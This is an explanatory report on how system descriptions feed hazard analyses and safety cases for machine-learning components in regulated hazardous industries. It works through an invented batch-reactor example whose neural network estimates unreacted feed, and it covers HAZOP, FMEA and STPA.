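# Linking system descriptions to safety cases for machine-learning components in regulated industries

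## Safety cases, hazard analysis and machine learning in hazardous plants

Process safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites that handle dangerous materials or large amounts of energy, such as chemical plants, refineries and offshore platforms. Ordinary workplace safety deals with falls, cuts and protective equipment such as gloves. *Day 166*, a list of differences between the two from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), starts with frequency. Process accidents are rarer, so a company that concentrates on its most common injuries can neglect the accident that would do the most damage. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because a badly protected plant can run for years without a disaster. Operators and regulators therefore rely heavily on written analysis, and three pieces of it matter most here.

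The system description records the system's parts, boundaries, interfaces, people, data, versions and conditions of use. The hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways the described system could cause harm, along with their causes, consequences and safeguards. A common method in the process industries is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guidewords, such as more flow, less cooling or no stirring, to each part of the described process. Safety requirements, derived from the hazards, are testable statements of what a part must or must not do for a hazard to stay controlled. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This definition is derived from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016)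 cites the standard for its requirement that the argument make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still uses nearly the same words.

Each document depends on the one before. A HAZOP team can apply guidewords only to what the description shows. If the drawings omit a valve, it gets no guideword, hazard record, requirement or place in the argument, and readers of the finished safety case may not notice the gap. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system". *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the same chain starting from the safety case, which should reflect the real facility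 accurately, identify its hazards by a thorough and systematic process, and set out a trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

A safety case can look complete and still miss a serious hazard. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the bulky safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft missed the danger of fuel leaking onto hot pipes. Such a leak caused a fire in 2006 that killed all 14 people aboard one Nimrod.

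### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. Feakins and colleagues date their formal introduction to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases* that the Act requires a licence, and that a standard condition of the licence requires a safety case.

The chemical industry got there by way of accidents. At Flixborough in England in 1974, several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped after a poorly executed modification to the plant, and the explosion killed 28 people. Two years later a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. A European directive followed, and in 1984 Britain put it into effect with regulations that made manufacturers write a safety report. (The term survives: a safety report is the document that British and EU law requires from the chemical sites with the largest hazardous inventories, and it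 does much of the work of a safety case.)

Those regulations did not apply offshore. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018) recount in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the first was that the operator should submit a safety case for each installation. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), head of the new offshore safety division at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained how this went beyond the onshore rules of the time. An onshore report only had to give certain information, while an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate. The duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for the site or installation, must demonstrate this.

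It is hard to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues point to studies that found little evidence of their effectiveness as a tool of regulatory oversight. Defenders of safety cases rely on examples. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform whose operator, while preparing a safety case, noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent some £6 million correcting the problem. He thinks the main benefit lies in this kind of discovery, more than in the finished document. If so, much depends on whether the people doing the analysis have an accurate picture of the plant.

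### What industry reports using AI for

HSE has tried to find out where AI is already used in the industries it regulates. The law in these industries sets goals without prescribing how to meet them, so, as HSE notes, it applies whatever the technology. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gathered 247 use cases from 14 sectors. HSE staff entered examples they knew of through their industry contacts into a database. Respondents to an anonymous online survey, which ran from August to November 2024 and reached people mainly through LinkedIn, answered seven questions about what they used AI for, what risks they saw and how they checked it. The team discarded 47 of the original 294 entries as invalid, among them duplicates, complaints about AI and wish lists. Of the remaining cases, 150 came from the survey.

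The team used a language model to sort the free-text descriptions by comparing each one with short definitions of four areas of use. Descriptions that did not match any definition closely enough went into "Other".

| Area of use | Typical examples | Share of the 247 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | Drafting risk assessments and procedures, analysing accident reports | 25.9% |
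| Control of plant and equipment | Autonomous vehicles, robots, industrial processes | 21.0% |
| Occupational monitoring | Cameras that check for protective equipment, fatigue detection | 16.2% |
| Maintenance | Predicting equipment failure, automated inspection | 3.6% |
| Other | Descriptions with no close match | 33.2% (82 cases) |

These percentages are approximate. The sorting was correct for 84% of a sample of 100 descriptions, and most errors occurred when people described several uses at once, which tended to put the entry in "Other". The maintenance figure is almost certainly too low, because drone inspections alone account for 6.1% in a finer classification of the same cases, and Chambers and colleagues count drone inspection as maintenance.

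The control category matters most for hazardous plants, but construction, transport and manufacturing dominate it, and in those sectors "control" often means steering a vehicle. The study also records AI in process plants, including models that set fill-level limits dynamically and monitor for overpressure. Chemicals was a prominent sector too, and accounted for a sizeable share of the document drafting. Some respondents used generative AI to help with HAZOPs, so AI is being used in hazard analysis as well as in the plants themselves.

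Between 6% and 11% of answers about the type of technology were "don't know", except for computer vision, where the figure was 23.5%. Chambers and colleagues suspect that many buyers acquire AI-enabled products without clearly understanding what is in them. Such buyers would struggle to describe the system, let alone analyse it.

The study is good evidence that companies put AI to these uses, but it doesn't reliably show how many do. The respondents chose themselves and described their own uses, and the study disclaims statistical representativeness. The invitation, HSE's *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024), asked for AI on trial as well as AI in use, so the count may include a fair number of pilots. The study also dates from 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) advertised a newer survey of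 AI in infrastructure and process industries, with responses due by 17 April 2026.

### A reactor with a neural network

An invented example, with invented figures, illustrates the difficulty. A batch reactor runs 400 batches a year of a heat-releasing reaction. The operator gradually adds one ingredient, the feed. While the feed reacts about as fast as it arrives, little of it builds up in the vessel, and the cooling system can remove the heat. If it arrives faster than it reacts, unreacted feed accumulates and can release its heat later. Reactions generally speed up as they get hotter, so a large accumulation can start to release heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. The temperature then climbs, which speeds the reaction further, in what engineers call a runaway.

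So the operator most wants to know how much feed remains unreacted, which an ordinary thermometer or flow meter does not show. In this plant, a neural network estimates that amount from other measurements, and the operator uses the estimate to set the feed rate. The developers trained the network on 1,200 past batches, equal to three years of production at the current rate, all of which used catalyst A.

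The machine-learning (ML) component is the trained model and the software that feeds it inputs and passes on its outputs. The AI-enabled system is the whole arrangement, including the operator and the reactor. Two conventional safeguards back up the model. A high-temperature trip stops the feed, and a relief system protects the vessel from excess pressure. Each is meant to be a protection layer, a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence without relying on the other layers. Respondents to the HSE study reported the same general pattern, with a person approving safety-critical outputs and a non-AI system running in parallel as backup.

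The network's underestimates are more dangerous than its overestimates. An estimate that is too high makes the operator feed more slowly than necessary, which mostly wastes time. An estimate that is too low makes the reactor appear further from its limit than it is, so the operator keeps feeding, unreacted material builds up, and the reaction can run away. The trip then stops any more feed from entering, but it does not affect the material already in the vessel.

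### Why training breaks the path from requirement to test

The network learned its task by supervised training, the method behind many industrial ML components. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input *x* with the correct output *y*. For the reactor, *x* would be a set of plant measurements at some moment and *y* the amount of unreacted feed at that moment, perhaps from laboratory analysis. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the task as approximating an unknown function in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, which also presents an assurance method called AMLAS. Some true relation *y* = *f*(*x*) produced the examples, and training is a search for a function *h* that is close to *f*. A formula called the loss measures how far *h*'s outputs are from the correct ones, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce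 the loss. The aim is generalisation, meaning good answers on inputs that were not among the examples.

For a high-temperature trip, the hazard analysis identifies a runaway reaction, which leads to a safety requirement to stop the feed when the temperature passes a set limit. An engineer meets this requirement with a sensor, some logic and a valve, and a technician tests it by simulating a high temperature and watching the valve close. Anyone who doubts that the requirement is met can identify the parts that satisfy it, each of which is listed in the system description.

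For the network, the hazard analysis might yield the requirement that it must not seriously underestimate the unreacted feed. Developers then train the network on data from 1,200 batches. No component inside the trained model corresponds to the requirement, and inspecting its parameters would not show whether the model meets it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, finds that the AI element lacks the usual way of deriving detailed requirements and tracing them into the implementation. The training data becomes the specification because, as Adelard observes, someone who could write down the correct behaviour for every possible input could probably program it without AI.

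A specification made of examples can contain conditions that nobody chose. The reactor network depends on catalyst A, because a different catalyst would change how fast the feed reacts and so how much of it remains. This dependence exists only in the training data, since no requirement or line of software mentions the catalyst. If a batch used another catalyst, the network would still produce a number, which might look plausible. The National Academies use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of mismatch between the training data and the conditions in which a model is used. An ML component's operating domain is the range of conditions in which it is meant to work, and somebody has to write "catalyst A" into this network's operating domain by hand.

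Adelard doubts that testing alone can be enough, because the output of an AI model is often an erratic function of its inputs. Good results at two neighbouring points are then weak evidence about the points between them, and nobody can test every input. This argument is strongest for images and video, which are Adelard's examples. Paterson and colleagues count over six million values in a single high-definition frame; a reactor's instruments supply far fewer. The reactor network's output can also be checked against a true answer, which is not always possible when a model judges what is in a picture. Tests could therefore reveal a good deal about how well the network handles catalyst A. But if the test batches come from the same three years as the training batches, they share the same gap, and the network could pass every test without anyone learning that the catalyst matters.

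The network is also awkward to repair. An engineer who finds the trip set too high can lower the setting and leave everything else alone. Correcting the network means changing the data or the training algorithm, and Adelard points out that this affects its behaviour across all inputs, including those it previously got right. Test results from before the change therefore no longer describe the model in use.

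The system description might cover all this in one line: "neural network, estimates unreacted feed". That line would be accurate, but it would give a HAZOP team no reason to ask about the catalyst.

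## What a system description must contain when one part is learned from data

A system description must include every fact on which a hazard record or a safety claim relies. One line was too little for the reactor's network, but a developer could write forty pages on the network's architecture and still never mention the catalyst. Suppose the safety case claims that the estimates are accurate enough to guide feeding. A new catalyst, a recalibrated flow meter or a retrained model would each put that claim in doubt, so all three belong in the description. The colour of the control-room display probably doesn't, unless the operator notices an alarm by its colour.

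This test is somewhat circular, because the hazard analysis starts from the description and the test needs the hazard records it produces. Engineers therefore have to iterate. They write a first draft from a checklist of things that commonly matter, the team analyses it, and whenever someone points out that a safeguard depends on another fact, they add that fact to the next draft.

### Documents that look similar

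The company that runs the reactor may already have several documents that could pass for a description of the ML component. One is a model card, a short summary that developers publish with a trained model. It usually gives the model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limitations. A thorough card for the reactor network might even mention catalyst A. But because a model card describes only the model, it would leave out which instruments supply the inputs, what the operator does with the estimate, and the reactor's high-temperature trip.

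A software specification sets out what a program must do, including the format of its inputs and outputs, its timing and its response to a missing signal. It describes the reactor temperature as a number that arrives every few seconds, and leaves out both the training data and the plant where the temperature is measured. The piping and instrumentation diagram, the standard engineering drawing of a process plant, shows vessels, pipes, valves, instruments and control loops, but no training data, model versions or operator tasks. If the network runs on a separate server, the drawing may not show it.

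The system description can refer to these documents by version instead of copying them. It adds the conditions of use and the links between the documents. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds a similar gap in AI auditing, where most assessments examine a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which it will operate, so the people who design or deploy it cannot tell when it will stop behaving as intended.

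### The AI-modulated system

Adelard's March 2026 report for ONR contains a broad checklist for the first draft of a system description. It describes an "AI-modulated system", which includes the plant, people and technology around an ML component, as well as the work that produced the component. Adelard avoids the more common term "AI-enabled" because it implies a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

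| Part of the model | Elements | Examples from the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Requirements, pre-trained models, commercial AI systems, AI providers, computing services, acceptance roles, assurance policies, governance, safety case | The firm that built the network; the manager who accepts it into service |
| Design time | Human factors, task and role analysis, training data, model design, designers, training, verification and validation roles | The 1,200 batches; the decision to let a person set the feed rate |
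| Design time and run time | Trained model, AI component, monitoring | The network, its software and the checks on its inputs |
| Run time | Other IT systems, data sources and the people who fill them, affected systems, user interfaces, operators, sensors, actuators, physical environment, people who could come to harm | Thermocouples, feed valve, operator, laboratory staff |

Regulation, ethical frameworks and the public sit outside the system but affect it.

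The system boundary should include the training data because a trained network's training record is the nearest thing it has to a drawing that explains how it works. A valve comes with such a drawing, so a plant description doesn't normally cover the factory that made it. Adelard notes that even training on the same data in a different order can significantly change the result.

The system boundary includes people because the safety argument depends on them. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in an AI component alone, so most of the justification has to come from the surrounding system. In a summary of its work for ONR, Adelard also argues that analysing algorithms in isolation cannot fully explain the behaviour and risks of AI. If a safety case claims that the operator will catch a bad estimate, it depends on what the operator can see, what they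 know and what they have time to do. Adelard warns that companies sometimes add a person as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors that are hard to spot. A description that records the operator's information and available time makes such an arrangement easier to recognise.

The model omits the relations between its elements because they differ from one system to another. Developers have to add how information flows, who makes each decision, and where two parts might interpret the same signal differently. These relations are easy to skip, since someone could tick "sensors" and "monitoring" on the checklist without noticing that the monitor depends on the same sensor as the learned model. Some elements won't apply to every system. For example, a system that only gives advice may have no actuators. The model also lists the safety case as an element, but a reference to the current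 version is enough. The safety argument is built on the description, so a description that had to include the whole argument would never be finished.

### What to record about the component

The purpose entry should state what the component does and how much authority it has. *EASA's guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Its scale runs from 1A, where the system adds to what a person knows, to 3B, where no person is involved. The reactor network would be at 1A. It would be at 1B if it helped the operator choose between feed rates, and at 2A if it adjusted the valve while the operator could check every decision and intervene. A system takes the level of its highest capability, and an applicant in doubt assumes the higher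 level. The paper does not yet cover level 3. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is now moving toward requirements for specific domains.

A model can have more influence than its formal authority suggests. The reactor network can't control the valve, but the operator has no direct measurement of unreacted feed and uses the network's estimate to set the rate. The description should therefore also record what other information the operator has for setting the rate.

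For the inputs, it should name each sensor, the processing between sensor and model, and anything else that uses the same signal. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, separates four sets of possible inputs:

- everything the software can accept
- what the model should expect in its intended use
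- what it may receive when something else has failed
- what an attacker might send it

The description should cover faults as well as the intended use, including what the reactor network receives when a thermocouple wire breaks. The reading may jump to the top or bottom of its scale, depending on how engineers configured the instrument. The description should also cover calibration, because the IET lists degrading sensors among the causes of drift, a gradual change in the input data.

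The entry on training data should give its source, dates and coverage, and what the developers removed. The IET cautions that discarding outliers can make a model less robust. If the reactor's developers dropped 18 batches because the cooling had faltered, the network has not been trained on faltering cooling. Data from a real plant contain few faults to begin with. Adelard points out that simulation can supply more, but the simulated faults are only as accurate as the simulation of the plant.

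A version number should identify the exact trained model, together with the data and training process that produced it. The decision threshold, the value at which the software turns a model's output into an alarm or a yes-or-no answer, needs its own entry because it can change while the model and its version number stay the same. For example, if a technician raises the reactor display's alarm threshold from 50 to 60 kilograms of unreacted feed, there will be fewer false alarms, but genuine alarms will come later.

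The description should cover monitors in similar detail, stating what each one measures, what it depends on and what happens when it raises an alarm. Adelard distinguishes environment monitors, which check the conditions and inputs, from behaviour monitors, which check the outputs, and health monitors, which check for signs of trouble inside the model. A health monitor often depends on the model it monitors. For example, it may use the confidence score that many models produce, but Adelard advises against treating that score as a probability.

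That response often involves a person. EASA asks applicants to record each user's role, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training, and to describe how people will work when the system performs normally and when it performs badly. The fallback is whatever the plant does without the model. Adelard expects few AI components to have a conventional substitute, so control usually passes to a person. The reactor has a simple fallback of feeding slowly on a fixed schedule, which makes batches longer. The description should also identify who supplies the model, data and computing services, and who can change them.

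### Writing down an operating domain

Describing the operating domain usually takes the most work. The car and aviation industries call it the operational design domain. EASA starts with a domain for the whole system and has developers refine it into one for the ML component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the component's domain from the system's domain, a breakdown of the system's functions and a description of how people will use the system. Its example is aircraft collision avoidance.

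A list of upper and lower limits only partly describes a domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides a domain into parameters, with their ranges, and the relations between those parameters. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed.

The relations matter for the reactor too. Suppose its training batches ran at 60–80 °C, with feed rates of 2–10 kilograms a minute. Taken separately, those ranges allow 9 kilograms a minute at 62 °C. No training batch ran that way, because the reaction is slow in a cool vessel and the feed would pile up. The plant's recipe caps the feed rate *F* according to the temperature *T*:

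*F*max = 4 × 2.5^((*T* − 60)/20)

The cap is 4 kilograms a minute at 60 °C, about 4.4 at 62 °C and 10 at 80 °C. On a graph of temperature against feed rate, the two ranges form a rectangle, and about 43% of it lies above the cap. A description that gave only the ranges would therefore permit operation in a large area where the network has no training data, including the corner with low temperature and high feed rate, where unreacted feed builds up most.

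Engineers can write a domain as a table, in a structured text format such as OpenODD, or as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A flat-sided shape can allow faster feeding at higher temperatures, but it can't follow the recipe's curve exactly. A straight line between the two ends of the curve would allow 7 kilograms a minute at 70 °C, but the recipe allows only about 6.3. Christensen and colleagues identify the same problem with the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data points. The hull can enclose conditions outside the true domain.

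Their alternative builds the domain from the data. Each recorded condition *x*ᵢ gets a score function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. The method then combines the scores for any new condition *x*:

α(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(*x*))

A condition that scores 0.5 from each of two recorded points and nothing from the rest gets a total of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It counts as inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold, which developers set using held-back data and a stated allowance for wrongly excluding good conditions. If they also have examples known to lie outside the domain, the method narrows the score functions that contribute most to the error until those examples fall below a lower limit. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and an aviation case.

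This method could follow the reactor's curved limit much more closely, but it wouldn't identify the catalyst as a factor, because the catalyst never varied in the data. People who know the chemistry still have to list what might differ next time.

A formal notation helps keep such a list organized. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) use a configuration language to write an operational design domain in machine-readable form, with a car as their example. They do this to preserve consistency and traceability across development and assessment.

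### Conditions that limits cannot check

Some conditions are easy to state but hard to check. Adelard gives the example of an object detector designed for certain lighting. Deciding whether an image meets that condition is much harder than comparing a few numbers with limits, and may not be possible with current technology. Another difficulty, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), is that boundaries drawn for the whole system do not always match boundaries in the data.

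The reactor has a problem similar to the lighting one, because a barcode scan can confirm that a drum contains catalyst A but not that the catalyst is still fully active after months in storage. Temperature and flow could stay within their limits while the reaction ran more slowly than the network was trained to predict. Adelard suggests either narrowing the domain to one that can be monitored or changing the surroundings so that the condition holds, for example by installing lights. To narrow the domain, the reactor's operators could accept only drums that the laboratory has tested within the past month. That would exclude some good catalyst, which is a usual drawback of narrowing a domain.

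Limits also don't show how often each condition occurs. Adelard wants the description of the operating environment to include these frequencies, because models tend to do best on the conditions most common in their training data. Suppose the network makes a serious underestimate once in 1,000 readings above 65 °C and once in 50 below it. If the reactor spends 5% of its time below 65 °C, about 0.2% of all readings are seriously low. If a new product raises that share to 50%, the figure rises to about 1%, although every reading is still within the permitted range.

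### Three hard cases

A supplier may refuse to disclose its training data, but the definition doesn't necessarily require the company to obtain all of it, only the facts on which its claims rely. A summary of the catalysts, temperatures, instruments and excluded batches might be enough to support a claim about the network's domain. Adelard asks for enough detail about a pre-trained model's data and domain to show that they are relevant to the application. If the supplier won't provide even that, the description should record the training data as unknown, and no claim should depend on it. The company could test the model on its own batches and base a more limited claim on the results. Such tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave only in particular circumstances. Adelard identifies backdoors as a risk when the origin of a model's code or data is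 unclear.

A model that keeps learning in use is harder to cover in a system description. If the reactor network updated itself after every batch, it would go through 400 versions a year, and a description of one version might be wrong a day later. The description could still record facts that hold for every version, such as a fixed cap on the output. Adelard would limit these models to uses where the system can tolerate anything they might later do. EASA's concept paper covers only models frozen at the time of approval. The IET considers learning during operation inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, which require engineers to assess and recheck each change before the system returns to service. A company can still collect new data during operation, train a replacement separately and describe it as a new version.

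The description should also extend beyond the software, although developers may want to stop there because the software is what they control and can document. The IET's guidance includes a diagram with three nested boundaries, around the machine learning, the software and the system. A failure passes outward through all three before it becomes a hazard, so a description of the software alone leaves out the hazard. It would include the temperature signal but not the thermocouple, and the estimate but not the feed valve. If the boundary is too wide, however, the document becomes too large for anyone to maintain. The test from the start of this section limits what to include, because a fact can be left out if no hazard record or safety claim relies on it.

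### A description of the reactor's network

A short description of the ML component might look like this. The numbers and labels are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and authority | Estimates the unreacted feed in the reactor every 10 seconds. The operator sets the feed rate; the network cannot move the valve. No instrument measures unreacted feed directly. |
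| Inputs | Reactor temperature from thermocouple T-101; feed flow from meter F-101; coolant flow and temperatures from three other instruments. |
| Operating domain | Catalyst A, laboratory-tested within the past month; 60–80 °C; feed rate from 2 kilograms a minute up to the recipe's cap; about 5% of running time below 65 °C. |
| Training data | 1,200 batches from this reactor, all with catalyst A, with laboratory measurements of unreacted feed. Developers removed 18 batches with cooling faults. |
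| Version and threshold | Model 2.3. The display raises an alarm at 50 kilograms of unreacted feed. |
| Monitors | Software checks the inputs against their ranges and the feed rate against the recipe's cap. A barcode scan checks the catalyst. Nothing checks the catalyst's activity during a batch. |
| Operator tasks | Adjust the feed rate using the estimate; stop the feed if the alarm sounds. |
| Fallback | If the estimate is missing or a check fails, feed at 2 kilograms a minute. |
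| Supplier | An outside firm trained the model. The company holds the training data and approves every new version. |
| Relations | T-101 supplies both the network and the high-temperature trip. The trip has no other temperature sensor. The relief system responds to pressure and does not use T-101. |

The last entry could easily have been left out. The piping and instrumentation diagram shows T-101 connected to the trip. The software specification lists an input called "reactor temperature, 10-second average", which the network reads from the plant's database. Both documents are correct, but someone has to trace the signal back through the database to find that they refer to the same thermocouple. A fault in that one sensor could therefore give the network a wrong temperature and also stop the trip from working.

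## Finding hazards from the description

Methods of hazard analysis differ mainly in the kind of description they start from. A HAZOP team works through a drawing of vessels and pipes. Failure modes and effects analysis uses a list of parts, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method, uses a diagram of who controls what. Each tends to find hazards that the others miss, but none can find a hazard that depends on an unrecorded fact.

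In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming it for a restart when the warming liquid, ethylbenzene, reacted with the catalyst. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains that both designers and operators had thought this reaction impossible. Earlier tests had supported that belief, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The analysts' understanding of the plant was out of date, so they had no reason to look for a runaway reaction.

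Participants at the Hazards Forum's *AI workshop*, which HSE hosted in Buxton, said that one of their priorities for AI was a strong link between the system description and the safety analysis. The link takes a different form in each method.

### HAZOP and the missing node

*PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) traces HAZOP to 1963, when three people at Imperial Chemical Industries met regularly for several months to examine the design of a phenol plant. A modern team works in much the same way. It divides the drawing into nodes, typically a vessel or a length of pipe. For each node, it combines guidewords with attributes such as flow or temperature to form deviations like "more flow". It then asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow and which safeguards exist, and recommends changes where the safeguards look weak.

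The results depend on who does the analysis and how. The consultancy Primatech notes that a plant can be divided into nodes in more than one way. It expects different divisions to give equivalent results, but says nobody has proved this empirically. *PHAs* recommends including operators, who know hazards that the design documents may not show. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards* (2025) found that how completely a HAZOP identifies safeguards varies significantly with the facilitator's experience. Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, warns that the method's formal structure can give a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive.

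The feed line would be a node on the reactor's piping diagram. The team would consider "more flow", write down "operator sets the feed too high" as a cause, and probably list the network's estimate of unreacted feed as a safeguard. They would then treat the network only as protection and would not ask how its estimate could go wrong.

To ask that, the team needs a node for information. SHARD, a HAZOP variant for computer systems, provides one by following data between components. Its guidewords are omission, commission (a service delivered when nobody needs it), early, late and value. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapts these guidewords for a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. The reactor's team could treat the path from the network to the operator as a node, because the system description records it.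 Three rows of its worksheet might look like this, again with invented details.

| Record | Deviation | Possible causes | What could follow | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | Less: the estimate is too low | Flow meter F-101 reads low; thermocouple T-101 reads high; few training examples below 65 °C | The operator keeps feeding, unreacted feed builds up and the reaction runs away | High-temperature trip; relief system | Calibrate F-101 monthly; test the network separately below 65 °C |
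| H-2 | No: the estimate stops updating | The software hangs; the plant database repeats old values | The batch looks steady while unreacted feed builds up | High-temperature trip; relief system | Display the time of the last update; treat 30 seconds without one as a missing estimate |
| H-3 | Other than: the estimate is plausible but conditions are outside the operating domain | A different catalyst; catalyst A that has lost activity | As in H-1, while every input looks normal | Barcode scan (wrong catalyst only); high-temperature trip; relief system | Take a laboratory sample early in the first batch from each new drum |

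H-1 does not list the display's 50-kilogram alarm as a safeguard because the alarm relies on the same estimate. If the estimate is 20 kilograms too low, the alarm won't sound until the actual amount reaches 70 kilograms.

The danger in H-2 depends on how long the display stays frozen. Suppose the plant's chemists have calculated that the cooling system might not contain the reaction if the vessel holds more than 80 kilograms of unreacted feed. The display freezes at 45 kilograms while the operator is feeding 8 kilograms a minute. If very little of the new feed reacts, the true amount could reach 85 kilograms in five minutes. A range check on the inputs wouldn't catch this, because the old values are still within their ranges.

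H-3 has the same consequence as H-1 but needs its own record because different safeguards apply. More testing with fresh catalyst A might reveal the errors in H-1, but not those that occur when a catalyst has lost its activity. Adelard advises against relying heavily at present on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, which developers might propose as a safeguard for H-3. It recommends that the hazard analysis explore what happens when a model receives data unlike its training data.

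### Failure modes and the shared thermocouple

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) began as a US military procedure in 1949. Analysts list the parts of a system, ask how each part could fail, and work out the causes and effects of each failure. Many teams also score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to rank the failures.

The method suits the equipment around the network. A thermocouple can read high, read low, freeze or break, and engineers have long experience of all four. The network's failure modes are harder to list. Treated as a single part, it has one obvious failure mode, "wrong estimate", which doesn't explain the cause. Its internal parameters don't fail in the usual sense either. When the plant switches to another catalyst, the estimate can become wrong even though the parameters have not changed. Leveson makes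 a similar point about software in general, which typically contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended.

FMEA is useful for T-101 because it lists in one place everything that depends on that thermocouple: the network, the high-temperature trip and the software that checks the feed rate against the recipe's cap.

A constant error in T-101 is less dangerous than it first appears, because it weakens one safeguard and makes the other more conservative. If the thermocouple reads 8 °C low, a trip set at 90 °C acts only at 98 °C. But the network also uses this reading, and a lower temperature implies a slower reaction, so the network will probably overestimate the unreacted feed and make the operator more cautious. If T-101 reads 8 °C high, the network will probably underestimate the unreacted feed, but the trip will act early, at 82 °C.

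A frozen reading can defeat both. Suppose the signal from T-101 sticks at 75 °C, and unusually cold coolant then brings the vessel down to 62 °C. The reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up. The cap check still uses 75 °C, so it allows almost 8 kilograms a minute when the recipe's limit at the true temperature is about 4.4. The network also receives 75 °C, which suggests that the feed is reacting quickly. Its coolant readings indicate otherwise, but the developers never trained it on that contradiction, so nobody can predict which reading will dominate. If it underestimates the unreacted feed, the alarm stays silent. When the accumulated feed finally reacts and the temperature passes 90 °C, the trip still receives 75 °C, so it does nothing. Of the safeguards in the description, only the relief system responds to a different measurement.

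The team records this as H-4, "T-101 frozen", and corrects H-1 through H-3, which all rely on the trip. The obvious fix is to give the trip its own temperature sensor.

A HAZOP team might have dismissed H-4 if it had considered the network and the trip separately. Miller and Lakhani describe how teams reject severe scenarios as "double jeopardy", assuming that several independent failures would have to happen at once. For H-4 a single failure is enough, but the team can only recognise this if the description connects both safeguards to the same instrument.

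### STPA and the diagram of control

STPA treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen while every component works as designed. Analysts first define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their possible actions and the feedback they receive. For each action, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to take it, omit it, mistime it, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead to these unsafe actions or omissions.

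In the reactor, the hazard is more than 80 kilograms of unreacted feed. The operator is a controller, setting the feed rate is a control action, and the network's estimate is feedback. Leveson emphasizes the process model, which is what a controller believes about the state of the process. The operator believes little unreacted feed is present because the display shows a low number, so a reasonable decision to keep feeding becomes unsafe.

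STPA also applies to the safeguards. The reactor's fallback of feeding at 2 kilograms a minute is sensible when the vessel contains 20 kilograms of unreacted feed. At 78 kilograms it could be dangerous, because the operator should stop feeding. The action in H-2 would switch to this fallback whenever the estimate stopped updating, so it needs revision. It could instead stop the feed until the laboratory has measured the contents. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with ML components, has a similar example in which an output check creates a hazard by suppressing correct answers.

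A simple control diagram would still leave out the catalyst. It would show the network as a box between the sensors and the operator, and the team could write "estimate is wrong" without learning why. Leveson's control structures can also include the organisations that develop a system. If the team adds the network's developers to the diagram, it can list "developers do not retrain the network after a catalyst change" as an unsafe omission, but only if someone knows that the catalyst affects the estimate.

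The other drawback is the amount of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. It therefore uses language models for some of the repetitive work.

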